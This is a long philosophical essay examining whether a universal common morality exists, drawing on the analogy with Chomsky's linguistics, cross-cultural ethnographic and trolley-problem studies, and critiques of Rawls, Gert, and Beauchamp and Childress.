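If common morality is like a single language, people everywhere use the same rules, and their verdicts differ only because they disagree about the facts or make mistakes. If it is like a language with dialects, some of the rules differ too. For example, many people in Scotland and western Pennsylvania say "the car needs washed", which other English speakers understand but think sounds wrong. Gert's view is between these two, because he thinks the rules and the procedure are the same everywhere but allows people to rank harms differently and to disagree about whom morality protects.

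Linguistics suggests a third possibility. Around 1980, Chomsky proposed that all human languages share certain fixed principles, which leave a limited number of options open. Children settle these options, which he called parameters, by listening to the people around them. For example, English speakers put a verb before its object, as in "eat rice", and "to" before the name of a city, as in "to Tokyo". Japanese speakers use the opposite order in both cases. A single parameter could account for both differences.

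Some defenders of universal moral grammar, including Dwyer and Hauser, have suggested that morality works in the same way. Every moral system might include a principle against unjustified harm to people, while each society decides whom the principle protects and how far good intentions excuse harm. Moral systems could then differ as much as English and Japanese do and still depend on one innate faculty.

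The philosopher Chandra Sripada argued in 2008 that this model fits morality badly. A parameter has only a few settings, but societies seem able to invent any number of rules about food, sex or ritual. Sripada argued instead that people have innate biases, which make some norms more likely to spread without limiting a society to a fixed set of options.

The model also predicts that moral differences will cluster. If a moral parameter resembles the one for word order, changing it should have several effects at once. For example, a society that excuses accidental harm might also be more lenient towards children and drunk people. Unless researchers find such clusters, calling a difference between two cultures a parameter does little to explain it.

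Beauchamp and Childress describe the common morality as a product of human experience and history, which communities teach and pass on as a profession does its code. Their account does not require an innate moral faculty. Similar norms could arise everywhere because people everywhere face similar problems, just as probably every language has a word for water without that word being innate.

### "All persons committed to morality"

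Beauchamp and Childress define the common morality as the norms shared by "all persons committed to morality", not by literally everyone. They add that it has authority in all communities, but a footnote limits this to cultures with "the requisite core of morally committed persons". A man who sees nothing wrong with killing is therefore not a counterexample, since he is not committed to morality. Apparently a whole culture of such men would not be a counterexample either.

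Critics object that this makes the claim true by definition. Baker (2022), in *Principles and Duties*, reports the complaint that nobody could refute the theory, because its defenders can dismiss anyone who disagrees as irrational or not committed to morality. The first kind of dismissal is more relevant to Gert. He thinks even wicked people know the moral system, so he cannot exclude them for lack of commitment. But he defines harms as what all rational persons avoid, so he can call anyone who disagrees with his list of harms irrational.

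Beauchamp defended the claim in *A Defense of the Common Morality* (2003), a reply to three critics. One of them, the bioethicist Leigh Turner, had asked how far this supposedly universal morality was really an Anglo-American liberal one. Beauchamp answered that it is consistent to call some norms universal and others not. He expected particular moralities to vary, but not the common morality.

Beauchamp argues that universal norms exist by starting from the purpose of morality, which he takes to be counteracting the conditions that make people's lives worse. He then identifies the norms that serve this purpose. On this view, strong conviction is not enough to make someone morally committed. Beauchamp's example is a Taliban fighter who is ready to die for the destruction of America but is not morally committed, because that cause does not promote human flourishing.

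This answer gives "committed to morality" some content, so the claim is no longer empty, since a person could want to make people's lives better and still see nothing wrong with lying. But the argument shows at most that societies need certain norms, not that people accept them.

Linguists also restrict whom they consult, testing a grammar of English on native speakers. They avoid circularity because they can identify native speakers without first checking whether those people accept the sentences in question. Beauchamp and Childress propose a similar test in their eighth edition but have not carried it out. Researchers would select people who accept one norm that any morally committed person could be expected to accept, such as nonmaleficence, and then find out which other norms these people share. This test is not circular either, because people who agree that they should not cause harm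 might agree about little else.

The philosopher Peter Herissone-Kelly doubts that the test would work. In *How to Deal with Counter-Examples to Common Morality Theory*, he points out that it can succeed only if everyone who accepts nonmaleficence also accepts the other norms of common morality. Beauchamp and Childress give no argument for this. They could treat it as a prediction, but if it proved false, they would have to shorten their list of shared norms and might have to drop one of the four principles.

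### A Buddhist counterexample

Herissone-Kelly tests the theory against a claim by R. E. Florida, who wrote in 1996 that Buddhist cultures have no principle of respect for autonomy. Florida argues that in Buddhist metaphysics nothing exists independently, so there are no truly separate individuals whose autonomy one could respect. Buddhists would easily pass the screening for nonmaleficence, because *ahimsa*, or non-harm, is central to their ethics.

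Beauchamp and Childress might reply that Buddhists would respect autonomy if they gave up their metaphysics. Herissone-Kelly answers that the theory is about norms people do hold, not norms they would hold in other circumstances. It would also be hard to find out what norms Buddhists would hold without their metaphysics. One could study lapsed Buddhists, but their new beliefs might have distorted their values in turn.

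Another possible reply is that Buddhists accept the principle of autonomy but think it applies to nobody. Herissone-Kelly imagines the last man on earth, who believes that only humans are owed beneficence. This man can still be committed to beneficence even though nobody is left to help. But he showed his commitment while other people were alive, whereas a lifelong Buddhist, if Florida is right, has never shown any commitment to autonomy.

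Florida may be wrong about Buddhists. Herissone-Kelly doubts that they are indifferent to coercion, and mentions events in Tibet and Myanmar. He adds that asking them whether they accept a principle of autonomy would not settle the matter, because people may be no more able to state their general principles than their rules of grammar. Their objection to coercion does not settle it either, since a Western observer may assume that it comes from respect for autonomy because her own objection does.

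The theory's defenders could instead reserve the word "morality" for systems that include respect for autonomy. A critic could then say that Buddhists follow a slightly different system, "morality*", which is no worse. This definition would make the universal claim true, but only of people who already follow a system that includes respect for autonomy.

Herissone-Kelly thinks the only reply that works is for Beauchamp and Childress to stop treating the principles as something that underlies people's more specific norms, and to treat them as a way of sorting those norms. A principle would then be correct if it was consistent with the norms grouped under it and organised them efficiently. A theorist in Myanmar might organise the same norms without mentioning autonomy and be equally correct. Herissone-Kelly does not regard this as relativism, because many sets of principles would still fit badly.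 He does not endorse the view, and suspects that Beauchamp and Childress would dislike it.

They would have good reason to, because anyone with rival principles that fit equally well could also claim to have found the universal ones. It would also mean giving up the search for operative principles.

The question of which principles people use may still have an answer, because two sets of principles can fit all the norms people already state and still imply different verdicts on a new case. Suppose a family tricks a lucid old man into swallowing a medicine he has refused. It cures him, and he never finds out. A principle against harm gives little reason to object to the trick, but respect for autonomy gives a strong one. If people who condemn soldiers for coercing protesters see nothing wrong with what the family did, their objection to coercion probably has more to do with harm than with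 autonomy. The question would have no answer only if no such evidence could ever separate the candidate principles.

### Shared topics or shared norms

Baker, a historian and philosopher of medical ethics, thinks common morality theory rests on a confusion. Every society may have norms about killing, sex, property and the care of the sick, but it does not follow that the norms are the same. In Baker's view, Beauchamp and Childress have mistaken the liberal morality of mid-twentieth-century America for eternal truths. He objects that their theory gives bioethicists no way to analyse moral change and does not help them cooperate across cultures with different moralities.

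Baker notes that no American medical society used the word "autonomy" in a code of ethics before 1979, when *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared. The word's absence does not show that nobody accepted the norm, since people can express it in other terms. In 1914, for example, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what is done with his own body.

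Nazi Germany is a harder case for Beauchamp and Childress. Baker cites Rudolf Ramm's textbook on medical law and professional duties, published there in 1943. German medical schools had compulsory lectures on the subject from 1939, and historians have found that the lecturers taught that human beings were unequal in worth and that there was a duty to keep the Aryan people pure. A student could have left these lectures believing that he was committed to morality. Beauchamp could say that this student, like the Taliban fighter, was not. That may well be right, but then the claim of universal agreement excludes people who took their moral duties seriously but were badly wrong about what those duties were.

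Beauchamp and Childress replied in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2022) that such critics misunderstand their position and offer alternatives that have serious problems. In the eighth edition of their book, they had already said that societies that abolished slavery came to apply the same norms to more people. But whom a norm protects is a large part of its content, so a slave-owner and an abolitionist can both say "treat people as equals" and disagree about nearly everything it requires.

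The same reply applies to the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, who regards medical ethics as an "uncommon" morality that cannot be derived from the common one. Most people may choose whom to help, repeat what they hear and avoid anyone they dislike, but doctors may not. Doctors may also do things that others may not, such as ask strangers about their sex lives and cut them open. If Rhodes is right, doctors have a separate moral language that they must learn in training.

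Rhodes's examples show that doctors should often act differently from other people, but this does not require different basic norms. A babysitter has to comfort a crying child whom a passer-by may leave to its parents, yet nobody thinks that babysitters have their own morality. Patients without medical training also seem able to recognise when a doctor has betrayed a confidence. Like Annoni's similar argument, hers is stronger when it concerns a doctor's duties.

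### What ethnographers recorded

Anthropologists' accounts of moral life in hundreds of societies offer evidence about norms that does not depend on philosophers' intuitions. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used such accounts to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people in every culture will regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good.

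The researchers used a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. Each society was covered by at least 1,200 pages of reliable ethnography, including work by someone who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, of which 761 indicated whether people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. These gave 962 observations, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs recorded that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

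*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) gives the percentage of the 60 societies in which each behaviour was found to be good. The right-hand column of this table adds the nearest match among Beauchamp and Childress's rules.

| Behaviour | Societies | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | Do not steal |
| Helping family | 78% | Nurture the young and dependent |
| Helping one's group | 73% | None |
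| Reciprocating | 72% | Keep your promises |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | None |
| Being brave | 53% | None |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | None, though the principle of justice is close |

The low figure for dividing resources does not mean most societies disapprove of it. Ethnographers may not have mentioned it, and the researchers left out general praise for sharing because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with kin, group members, friends or people in general. But the researchers also made approval easy to find by telling coders that the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough to count as a positive moral judgement.

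These results are good evidence against the view that moral norms vary without limit. They also partly answer Baker, because wherever there was evidence, the societies approved of respecting property rather than just having some norm about it. The norm may still be narrow, since the researchers' definition of respecting property includes not stealing "from your group at least", which is compatible with raiding other groups.

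The study provides much less evidence about the norms at the centre of Gert's system. None of the seven behaviours corresponds to "do not kill" or "do not cause pain". The researchers counted revenge as a form of reciprocity, avenging a dead relative as helping family, and going to war to defend one's group as helping the group. Some of the 961 positive observations may therefore record approval of killing. The researchers also did not test how people rank these values, though they noted 18 further examples of conflict between them, half of them between family and group.

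Alfano and colleagues extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They listed terms associated with upholding or violating each of the seven values, expanded the lists with a database of related words, and removed irrelevant suggestions by hand. They again found evidence of most of the seven values in most societies and in every region. The results varied slightly by region and by how people obtained their food.

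A larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, but counting words is a cruder method than reading paragraphs. The word "loyal" can appear in a passage about someone disloyal, and may be the ethnographer's word rather than a local one. Both studies also searched for values that the researchers had chosen in advance. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether such frameworks cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. It derives its categories from traditional lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment. This could reveal shared norms that nobody had thought to look for, as well as norms peculiar to one place.

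### How much intentions matter

Two societies can agree that poisoning a well is wrong but disagree about how much it matters whether the poisoner meant to do it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues studied such judgements in ten societies (*Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, 2016). Eight were small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small-scale farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Participants judged stories in which someone stole, hit another person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either deliberately or by accident. Other stories varied the circumstances, for example by having the person act in self-defence.

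According to Medical Xpress (2016), people in all ten societies studied took intentions and circumstances into account, but people in the two Western societies gave them more weight. Barrett and colleagues report that in some cases intentions made no difference. They suggest that the pattern in industrialised societies may reflect fairly recent norms rather than an inherent feature of human moral judgement.

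This result is a problem for Gert, whose system requires everyone to recognise the same morally relevant features. His ninth question is about whether someone acts intentionally or only knowingly, which is slightly different from whether they act deliberately or by accident. But people who treat an accidental poisoning exactly like a deliberate one would probably not care much about the difference between a torturer, who intends to cause pain, and a dentist, who only knows that he will. Beauchamp and Childress could accept the result more easily, as a difference in how communities specify the norm against causing harm.

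The anthropologist Dan Sperber wrote in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that he saw many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses in the study. One reason for caution is that a verdict on a short story may combine several judgements. A participant who says that poisoning the well was "very bad" may be blaming the poisoner, or may be thinking of the people who drank from it.

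Research in Madagascar shows how this can happen. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people seem to ignore intention when they respond to incest. They expect catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Punishment may fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand the role of intention when they discuss other wrongs, and even when they discuss incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that these people are considering both whether the couple are to blame and, more troubling to them, what incest would mean for society.

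The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. For example, a shop may charge a customer for a vase he knocked over by accident, though nobody thinks he is wicked. The ten societies might therefore share the distinction between blame and liability but apply it in different cases. To find out, researchers would have to ask separately whether the person did wrong, whether he is a bad person and what he owes.

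People may also rely on features that Gert's list leaves out. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people condemn a wrong less severely when it happened long ago or far away, or when a local authority had approved it. It found substantial evidence that these factors affect adults' judgements in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. None of Gert's ten questions covers them. He could call the effect a failure of performance, or point out that people can be less upset by a distant murder and still consider it murder. But the effect fits awkwardly with Beauchamp and Childress's statement that we rightly judge all human conduct by the standards of the common morality.

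### Trolley cases around the world

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad et al., 2020) reports that people in every country were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. People were more likely to reject sacrifices in countries where it is hard to leave friends and find new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more reason to show that they can be trusted not to sacrifice anyone.

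This is stronger evidence that people respond to the same features of a case than that they reach the same verdict. Whatever makes the footbridge case worse than the switch case seems to affect people in all 42 countries, even though they disagree about whether to push the man. But the order holds for each country's average, and some people in every country may see no difference between the cases. The participants were volunteers on a website, and may have had more in common with one another than with their neighbours.

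Bago and colleagues (2022) tested two of the features directly, in a study of 27,502 people from 45 countries. They repeated Greene's experiments, in which people objected more to a killing when the agent used his own muscles. The effect appeared in all three of their country groups, Western, Eastern and Southern. They also confirmed that it depends on whether the harm is intended in Western countries, but their evidence from the other two groups was inconclusive. They found no strong link between how individualist or collectivist people were and the judgements they made.

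Large online studies miss people who live without the internet, and the smaller studies that reach them give mixed results. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more was high in a Nicaraguan farming population. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan morality*, put similar dilemmas to rural speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. Like people in industrialised countries, these villagers judged harm worse when it was a means than when it was a side effect. But they did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. The villagers' answers to further questions suggested that they understood the stories and saw that actions play a greater causal role than omissions.

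If that result holds up elsewhere, the distinction that English speakers found easier to state, between acting and failing to act, would be the one that varies more between cultures, contrary to what one might expect. This may be because people can teach it to one another. The variation would also matter for Gert, since his distinction between rules and ideals depends heavily on the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

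Researchers have done less to compare how people rank harms. In a supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues describe older research in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated various offences. They broadly agreed on how the offences ranked and how much official punishment was appropriate. This is more agreement than Gert requires, but it is easy to agree that robbery is worse than a minor offence. Gert's examples of reasonable disagreement involve harder questions, such as whether a patient in severe pain is better off dead, and a ranking of crimes does not show how people in these countries would answer those.

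## Whether a description of moral judgement can say what is right

If researchers found a set of moral principles that people in every country use, they would still have to show that anyone ought to follow them. Nearly everyone in a community can be wrong about what is permissible. Owning slaves was wrong in ancient Athens, even though most free people there apparently saw nothing wrong with it. Speakers of a language, by contrast, cannot all be wrong about its grammar, so if everyone who spoke English came to say "the red big dog", that would be correct English.

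Critics raised this objection soon after Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. It threatens the methodological claim that people's judgements are the test of a moral theory. It doesn't affect the modest claim that people know a moral system without being able to state it, because that could be true even if the system were terrible.

### Four critics of Rawls

The British philosopher R. M. Hare objected in 1973 that Rawls was using the wrong kind of evidence. *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics* (Prevett, 1990) quotes the passage. Hare accepts that linguists may test a grammar against what people say when speaking carefully, because speakers are the final authority on their own language. But he argues that people's moral judgements can test only an anthropological theory about what people *think* they ought to do. An anthropologist who finds that villagers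 think it wrong to whistle at night has not learned whether it is wrong. If Hare is right, even a perfect description of everyone's judgements does not support any moral principle.

Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, added two objections in 1974. First, if a theory is valid because it fits someone's considered judgements, people from two societies may arrive at different theories, each valid for its own society. Second, he asked why anyone should trust these judgements, which might come from discarded religions, from warped views of sex, or from customs that helped a group survive in conditions that no longer exist. If they do, he thought it would be better to forget them and start again from principles as close to self-evident as we can find. This objection would apply even to a judgement that everyone shared, since everyone might have inherited the same mistake. But Singer's own starting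 points would also have to seem right to somebody, so he is trusting very general judgements over particular ones.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made a narrower objection in 1973. He argued that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but that ordinary people can agree in condemning something that isn't wrong. A plausible enough moral theory can therefore change people's intuitions, whereas a linguistic theory only has to explain them. If he is right, agreement does not settle a moral question, though it could still be some evidence.

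The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was friendlier to the comparison, but he argued that Rawls's method makes no sense if moral judgements report moral facts. On what he called the natural model, a moral philosopher is like a naturalist who works out an animal's shape from fragments of its bones. On the constructive model, the philosopher is like a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves the animal that best fits them.

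Dworkin imagines an official who thinks it unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as murder, but also thinks that guilt depends only on what a person intended. Under the natural model, she should keep both beliefs and hope that someone will find a principle that reconciles them, as an astronomer keeps two sound observations that he cannot yet explain together. Under the constructive model, she must give up one of them, because officials owe the public decisions that they can defend by consistent principles. Rawls's method fits the constructive model. It allows someone whose other convictions are utilitarian to set aside his belief that slavery would be wrong even if it increased total welfare, although the belief still seems sound to him. Under the natural model, this would be discarding evidence because it didn't fit the theory.

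If Dworkin is right, moral principles can have authority without describing a pre-existing moral reality. But on his view, that authority comes from a duty to be consistent. This duty is a moral idea, and no description of people's judgements could supply it.

### Mikhail's replies

Mikhail answers Hare by separating the problem of describing people's moral judgements from the problem of justifying moral principles. He thinks that Rawls worked on both but compared only the first to linguistics. Hare was therefore attacking an inference from description to justification that Rawls had not made. Mikhail reads Rawls's remarks on grammar fairly, but if the comparison is only about description, Hare could accept all of it and still say that it has no bearing on what is right.

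Mikhail replies to Nagel that agreement among native speakers is not decisive even in linguistics. Nearly everyone at first rejects the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, but linguists count it as grammatical, and they need a theory to decide which reactions to discount. Similarly, a widely shared moral judgement might result from fear or self-interest and not reflect the principles of the people who make it. A theory of moral competence therefore need not endorse whatever people agree on.

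According to Mikhail, Dworkin's two models are a false choice. Moral principles could be real features of the human mind, as a grammar is on Chomsky's account, without belonging to a moral order independent of human beings. Researchers could then discover them as a naturalist discovers a skeleton, and could discard a prejudiced judgement without tampering with the evidence. This is a good answer as far as description goes, but it doesn't explain why an official should obey the principles in her own head, whereas Dworkin's duty of consistency at least offered a reason.

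### A community whose considered judgements are bad

Mikhail's reply to Nagel works well for a lynch mob, whose members are angry and may be ashamed the next day. It is harder to apply to slavery, which its supporters defended for generations in books, sermons and court rulings. Whether their verdicts count as considered judgements depends on the conditions for such judgements, which Rawls set out most fully in his 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*.

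Rawls describes a competent judge as someone of at least normal intelligence who knows the relevant facts, keeps an open mind and tries to allow for his own prejudices. The judge must also be able to imagine all the interests in conflict and give each the care he would give it if it were his own. His verdict counts as a considered judgement only if he has nothing to gain or fear from it, has inquired into the facts, has let everyone concerned state their side, and feels certain. Competent judges at other times and places must generally have reached the same verdict in similar cases. Rawls also requires that the case be a real one, which would exclude every trolley verdict that Mikhail relies on.

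A plantation owner fails several of these conditions. He profits from slavery, and he has not given the people he owns a fair hearing. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, told an audience in 1852 that no man "does not know that slavery is wrong for him". If Douglass was right, the slave-owner already had a principle that condemned slavery but refused to apply it to other people, as Mikhail's argument requires. Enslaved people were also members of these communities, so the claim that a whole community accepted slavery leaves them out.

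Calling the slave-owner's view a failure of performance requires evidence that something distorted it. Prevett suggests that theories of how self-interest, self-esteem and insecurity affect moral judgement could help identify such distortions, as theories of memory do in linguistics. They could also answer the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection that the comparison with linguistics gives no grounds for choosing between conflicting moral beliefs. If self-interest was distorting people's judgement of slavery, those with less at stake should have turned against it sooner. The history of the northern United States fits this fairly well. Vermont's constitution banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began to phase slavery out in 1780, but New York and New Jersey, which had many more slaves, began only in 1799 and 1804. However, slave-owners' political power could also explain the delay.

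Slavery also had defenders who owned no slaves. A minister in a slave state might have no slaves or slave-owning relatives, read widely, and calmly conclude that some people are meant to serve others. Rawls could exclude him for failing to give the slaves' interests the same care as his own. But requiring equal care is close to a moral principle, and it is the one the minister rejects. He may vividly imagine a slave's suffering and still think it matters less than a white man's.

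Rawls anticipated a charge of this kind. He refused to define competent judges by the principles they accept, because it would then be circular to support those principles by pointing out that competent judges use them. Instead, he chose qualities he thought help people gain knowledge, and contrasted this approach with ideologies, which reserve moral insight for one race, class or institution. This is a reasonable defence of requiring judges to have intelligence and knowledge of the facts. For sympathy, he could say only that people believe it is necessary for fair decisions, and the minister has a different idea of fairness.

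Linguists have no condition like this one. They discount a tired speaker's reaction because it misrepresents his grammar, whereas Rawls would discount the minister's verdict even if it represented the minister's moral competence perfectly. Mikhail can limit failures of performance to things like haste, fatigue and personal gain, but then some defences of slavery may turn out to be products of competence. He can exclude those defences by adding a lack of equal concern, but he is then using a moral standard to decide what the description will contain.

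Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree does not help much. If they disagree about slavery, he excludes the abolitionist's verdict from the considered judgements along with the slave-owner's, and if they all accept slavery, the requirement does not exclude their verdict.

The exposure of newborns is a harder case, because the victims cannot object. Some ancient Greek parents left unwanted infants outdoors to die, and a calm observer with nothing to gain might have found this acceptable. Either he overlooked an important interest, or he was right that a newborn's interest in living counts for little. Which of these is true is a moral question, and nobody could answer it by studying how he reached his verdict.

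### What presumption a description can carry

Mikhail does not claim that a description settles what is right. He attributes to Rawls the view that principles which explain considered judgements have a presumptive claim on us. On this view, the claim is stronger if the principles also help to explain how people acquire a moral sense, and stronger still if someone can prove that rational people would choose them. Rawls made a similar point in 1951, when he wrote that if reasonable principles for deciding moral questions exist, the principles that fit the considered judgements of competent people will presumably come close to them.

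Demont (2013) objects in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that reflective equilibrium cannot produce any "ought" that the judgements and principles did not already contain. The same problem arises inside Mikhail's model of how people judge. Labelling a death as a bad effect does not imply that anyone should avoid causing it. The prohibition enters later, when the mind classifies an act as a legal wrong such as battery. Demont asks how people would come to have this concept. They might be born with it or absorb it from those around them, but neither origin would by itself justify the prohibition.

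Prevett would not regard this as a defect. Prevett agrees that no set of non-moral statements implies a moral one, and concludes that any justification of a moral theory has to include some moral beliefs. "Slavery is unjust" is such a belief, whereas "Most people think slavery is unjust" is a statement about psychology. On Prevett's reading, Rawls starts from people's moral beliefs themselves, so he does not have to derive an "ought" from a psychological fact.

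This also weakens Hare's objection, because a theory need not be about the judgements that serve as evidence for it. Historians use soldiers' letters as evidence of what happened in a battle, not only of what the soldiers believed. But the letters are good evidence because the soldiers were there. Anyone who uses moral judgements as evidence of what is right needs a similar reason to think the people making them are in a position to know.

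Ross, the philosopher whose list of separate duties Beauchamp and Childress follow, called the convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics, and compared them to the sense-perceptions on which natural science relies. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, argues that Ross's followers have two separate tasks, finding out what mature people believe and defending the claim that such people's considered judgements are especially trustworthy. Schwind thinks Mikhail's experiments can help with the first task. They cannot help with the second, because they record people's verdicts without an independent measure of whether those verdicts are correct.

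A description is more useful to someone who already trusts most of her judgements. An early review of Rawls in The New York Review of Books compared the moral philosopher to a linguist looking for the principles behind word order. According to the reviewer, a good theory separates the central cases of justice from the peripheral ones and shows how the central ones are related. Suppose a woman is sure it is wrong to read her neighbour's letters, but unsure whether she may look through an old phone he has thrown away. If she knew the principle behind her judgement about the letters, she could ask whether it covers the phone. The principle would give her no new reason to trust her judgement about the letters, but she is already sure of that judgement.

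Learning what causes a judgement can also make people trust it less. Greene's experiments suggest that people object more to a killing when the killer uses his own muscles, and someone who discovers this about herself may decide to ignore the difference. In his 1951 paper, Rawls set the causes of moral judgements aside as irrelevant, because he wanted only principles that would yield the same verdicts. Mikhail cannot set them aside, because he is looking for operative principles, the ones that produce the verdicts. Any presumption in favour of an operative principle has to survive our finding out what the principle is, and a presumption in favour of the one about muscles probably would not.

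### Gert's appeal to rationality

Gert justifies morality by arguing that it is rational to endorse the moral system and to follow it, according to the McMaster University course notes *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*. He does not think that people's use of the system gives it authority. Justifying the system is also different from showing that he has described it correctly, so his argument could succeed even if Arras were right that people have never judged in the way Gert describes.

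Gert defines rational action as any action that is not irrational. An action is irrational if it harms the agent, or makes harm to the agent more likely, and there is no adequate reason for it. A reason is a fact about how the action reduces harm or brings some benefit, whether to the agent or to anyone else. Merely wanting to do something is not a basic reason for doing it. A reason is adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people believe that it is. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger harms the donor, but it is not irrational, because many otherwise rational people think saving the stranger's life is worth the harm.

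The argument for endorsing morality has a further condition, which Gert calls "the blindfold of justice". People must use only beliefs that all moral agents share, which leaves out religious and scientific beliefs as well as facts about their own position in life. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any moral agent can harm any other, nobody wants to suffer harm, and everybody is fallible and can be deceived.
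2. Morality protects moral agents from harm.
3. Others will therefore see anyone who does not endorse morality as a danger, which makes them more likely to harm him.
4. None of the shared beliefs gives him an adequate reason to run this risk.
5. It is therefore irrational not to endorse morality publicly.

This conclusion is about what people endorse in public, so a hypocrite could satisfy it. Gert claims only that acting morally is always rationally *allowed*. If obeying a moral rule requires no sacrifice from someone, it cannot be irrational. If it does require one, that sacrifice is relevant to whether he may break the rule. If the sacrifice is large enough to justify breaking the rule, he is not morally required to make it. Otherwise he has an adequate reason to make it, so obeying is still not irrational.

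Acting immorally can be rational too, and a slave-owner who grows rich may not be mistaken about his own interests. Gert thinks people do far more harm when they act immorally out of racism, nationalism or religion, often to their own detriment, than when they do so out of self-interest.

The blindfold introduces the moral premise. It keeps the slave-owner from knowing that he has overseers and a militia on his side. Without it, he can see that he runs little risk by denying protection to slaves, since his neighbours will trust him as long as he deals honestly with them. Gert explains the restriction by saying that a system that applies to everyone cannot depend on beliefs that only some people hold. But the slave-owner would be content with a system that protects only people like him, and telling him that he must justify his conduct to everyone already demands that he be impartial.

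Someone who accepts that demand has a strong argument for reform. Slavery deprives moral agents of freedom, and nobody behind the blindfold could safely allow it, whatever the free members of a slave society thought. Gert can therefore treat abolition as people coming to follow a moral system that had not changed. He offers less support to a reformer who wants to protect infants or animals. The argument does not cover them because they are not moral agents, and Gert accepts that rational people disagree about how far to protect them.

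### The aims of morality

Beauchamp and Childress justify the common morality partly by its purpose, which Beauchamp takes to be counteracting whatever makes people's lives worse. The British philosopher G. J. Warnock had made a similar argument in his 1971 book *The Object of Morality*. On this view, a norm against lying has authority because people live worse when they cannot believe one another, and it would keep that authority even in a community whose members lied without guilt.

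Much of this argument is factual, and social scientists could test it by comparing groups with different norms. The moral premise is that people's lives ought to go well. To condemn slavery, the argument also needs the premise that everyone's life counts, since a slave-owner can agree that institutions should improve people's lives but count only the lives of free people. Beauchamp and Childress include a rule of equal moral consideration among the shared norms. But if the aim of morality is supposed to justify that rule, the aim cannot already depend on it.

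They justify more detailed norms by appealing to coherence. A hospital can justify its consent policy by showing that the policy fits the shared norms, the hospital's other rules and the medical facts. If the shared norms already have authority, the policy can gain authority by fitting them. But coherence alone cannot create authority, since a slave code may be as coherent as the pirates' creed.

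Their approach gives reformers a fixed standard for criticising the particular morality of a profession or a country. Criticising the common morality itself is harder, but Beauchamp allows for occasional changes in its norms, so a reformer could argue that an accepted norm was making people's lives worse. He would then be judging the norm by its purpose, and could no longer be answered merely by pointing out that everyone shared it.

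### A common morality for one group

Strong, the bioethicist who disputed Gert's treatment of medical cases, did not think a common morality had to be universal. In 2008, he distinguished the claim that people share a morality from the claim that they ought to share certain norms. He argued that nobody had successfully defended the universal version of the first claim, but he found both plausible for a single country. A country's common morality could then be the basis of its bioethics.

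Strong (2009), in *Exploring questions about common morality*, also discusses Plato's *Protagoras*, in which the sophist Protagoras tells a myth about Zeus ordering that everyone receive a share of justice, because cities could not exist if only a few people had it. Cities could exist if the people within each one shared a sense of justice, even if it differed somewhat from one city to the next, so the myth supports Strong's position at least as well as it supports a universal morality.

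What one country's people agree on is easier to find out than what all humanity agrees on, but it is harder to explain why their agreement should bind anyone. An American who rejects her compatriots' view of assisted dying can ask why living among them obliges her to accept it. One answer is that people who share hospitals and courts owe each other decisions based on shared norms. Dworkin's constructive model suits this answer, since he accepts that different societies may construct different principles. But this obligation is itself a moral one, and it must be more than another local norm, because otherwise the dissenter could reject it too.

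The answer is fairly persuasive for the wording of a consent form, where a country needs some rule and several would do. It is much less persuasive for slavery, because the group whose norms are supposed to count may have excluded the people it enslaved. A reformer can appeal to norms that the group professes, as Douglass did when he held Americans to the Declaration of Independence. But a reformer whose society had no such norm would need an outside standard to show that she was right and everyone else was wrong.

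A change in medicine shows how these accounts differ on moral reform. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors similar questions in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients. For Gert, the earlier doctors were breaking the rule against deceiving, at least where the truth would have had no serious ill effects, and the later ones stopped. Beauchamp and Childress could say that the principle of respect for autonomy stayed the same and doctors came to specify it better. A follower of Strong could say that the common morality of American medicine, or of the country as a whole, had changed.

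The surveys cannot show that this was an improvement. The best reason to think it was an improvement is that a patient who knows her diagnosis can plan for it. That reason was just as good in 1961, when most of the doctors did not act on it.

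## How moral rules can be learned from examples

Every child develops, from a limited number of cases, a moral system that covers cases she has never met. A machine meant to judge as people do would have to do the same. The difficulty depends on how complicated the system is and how much the cases reveal about it. If they reveal too little, the learner must already have the information they leave out.

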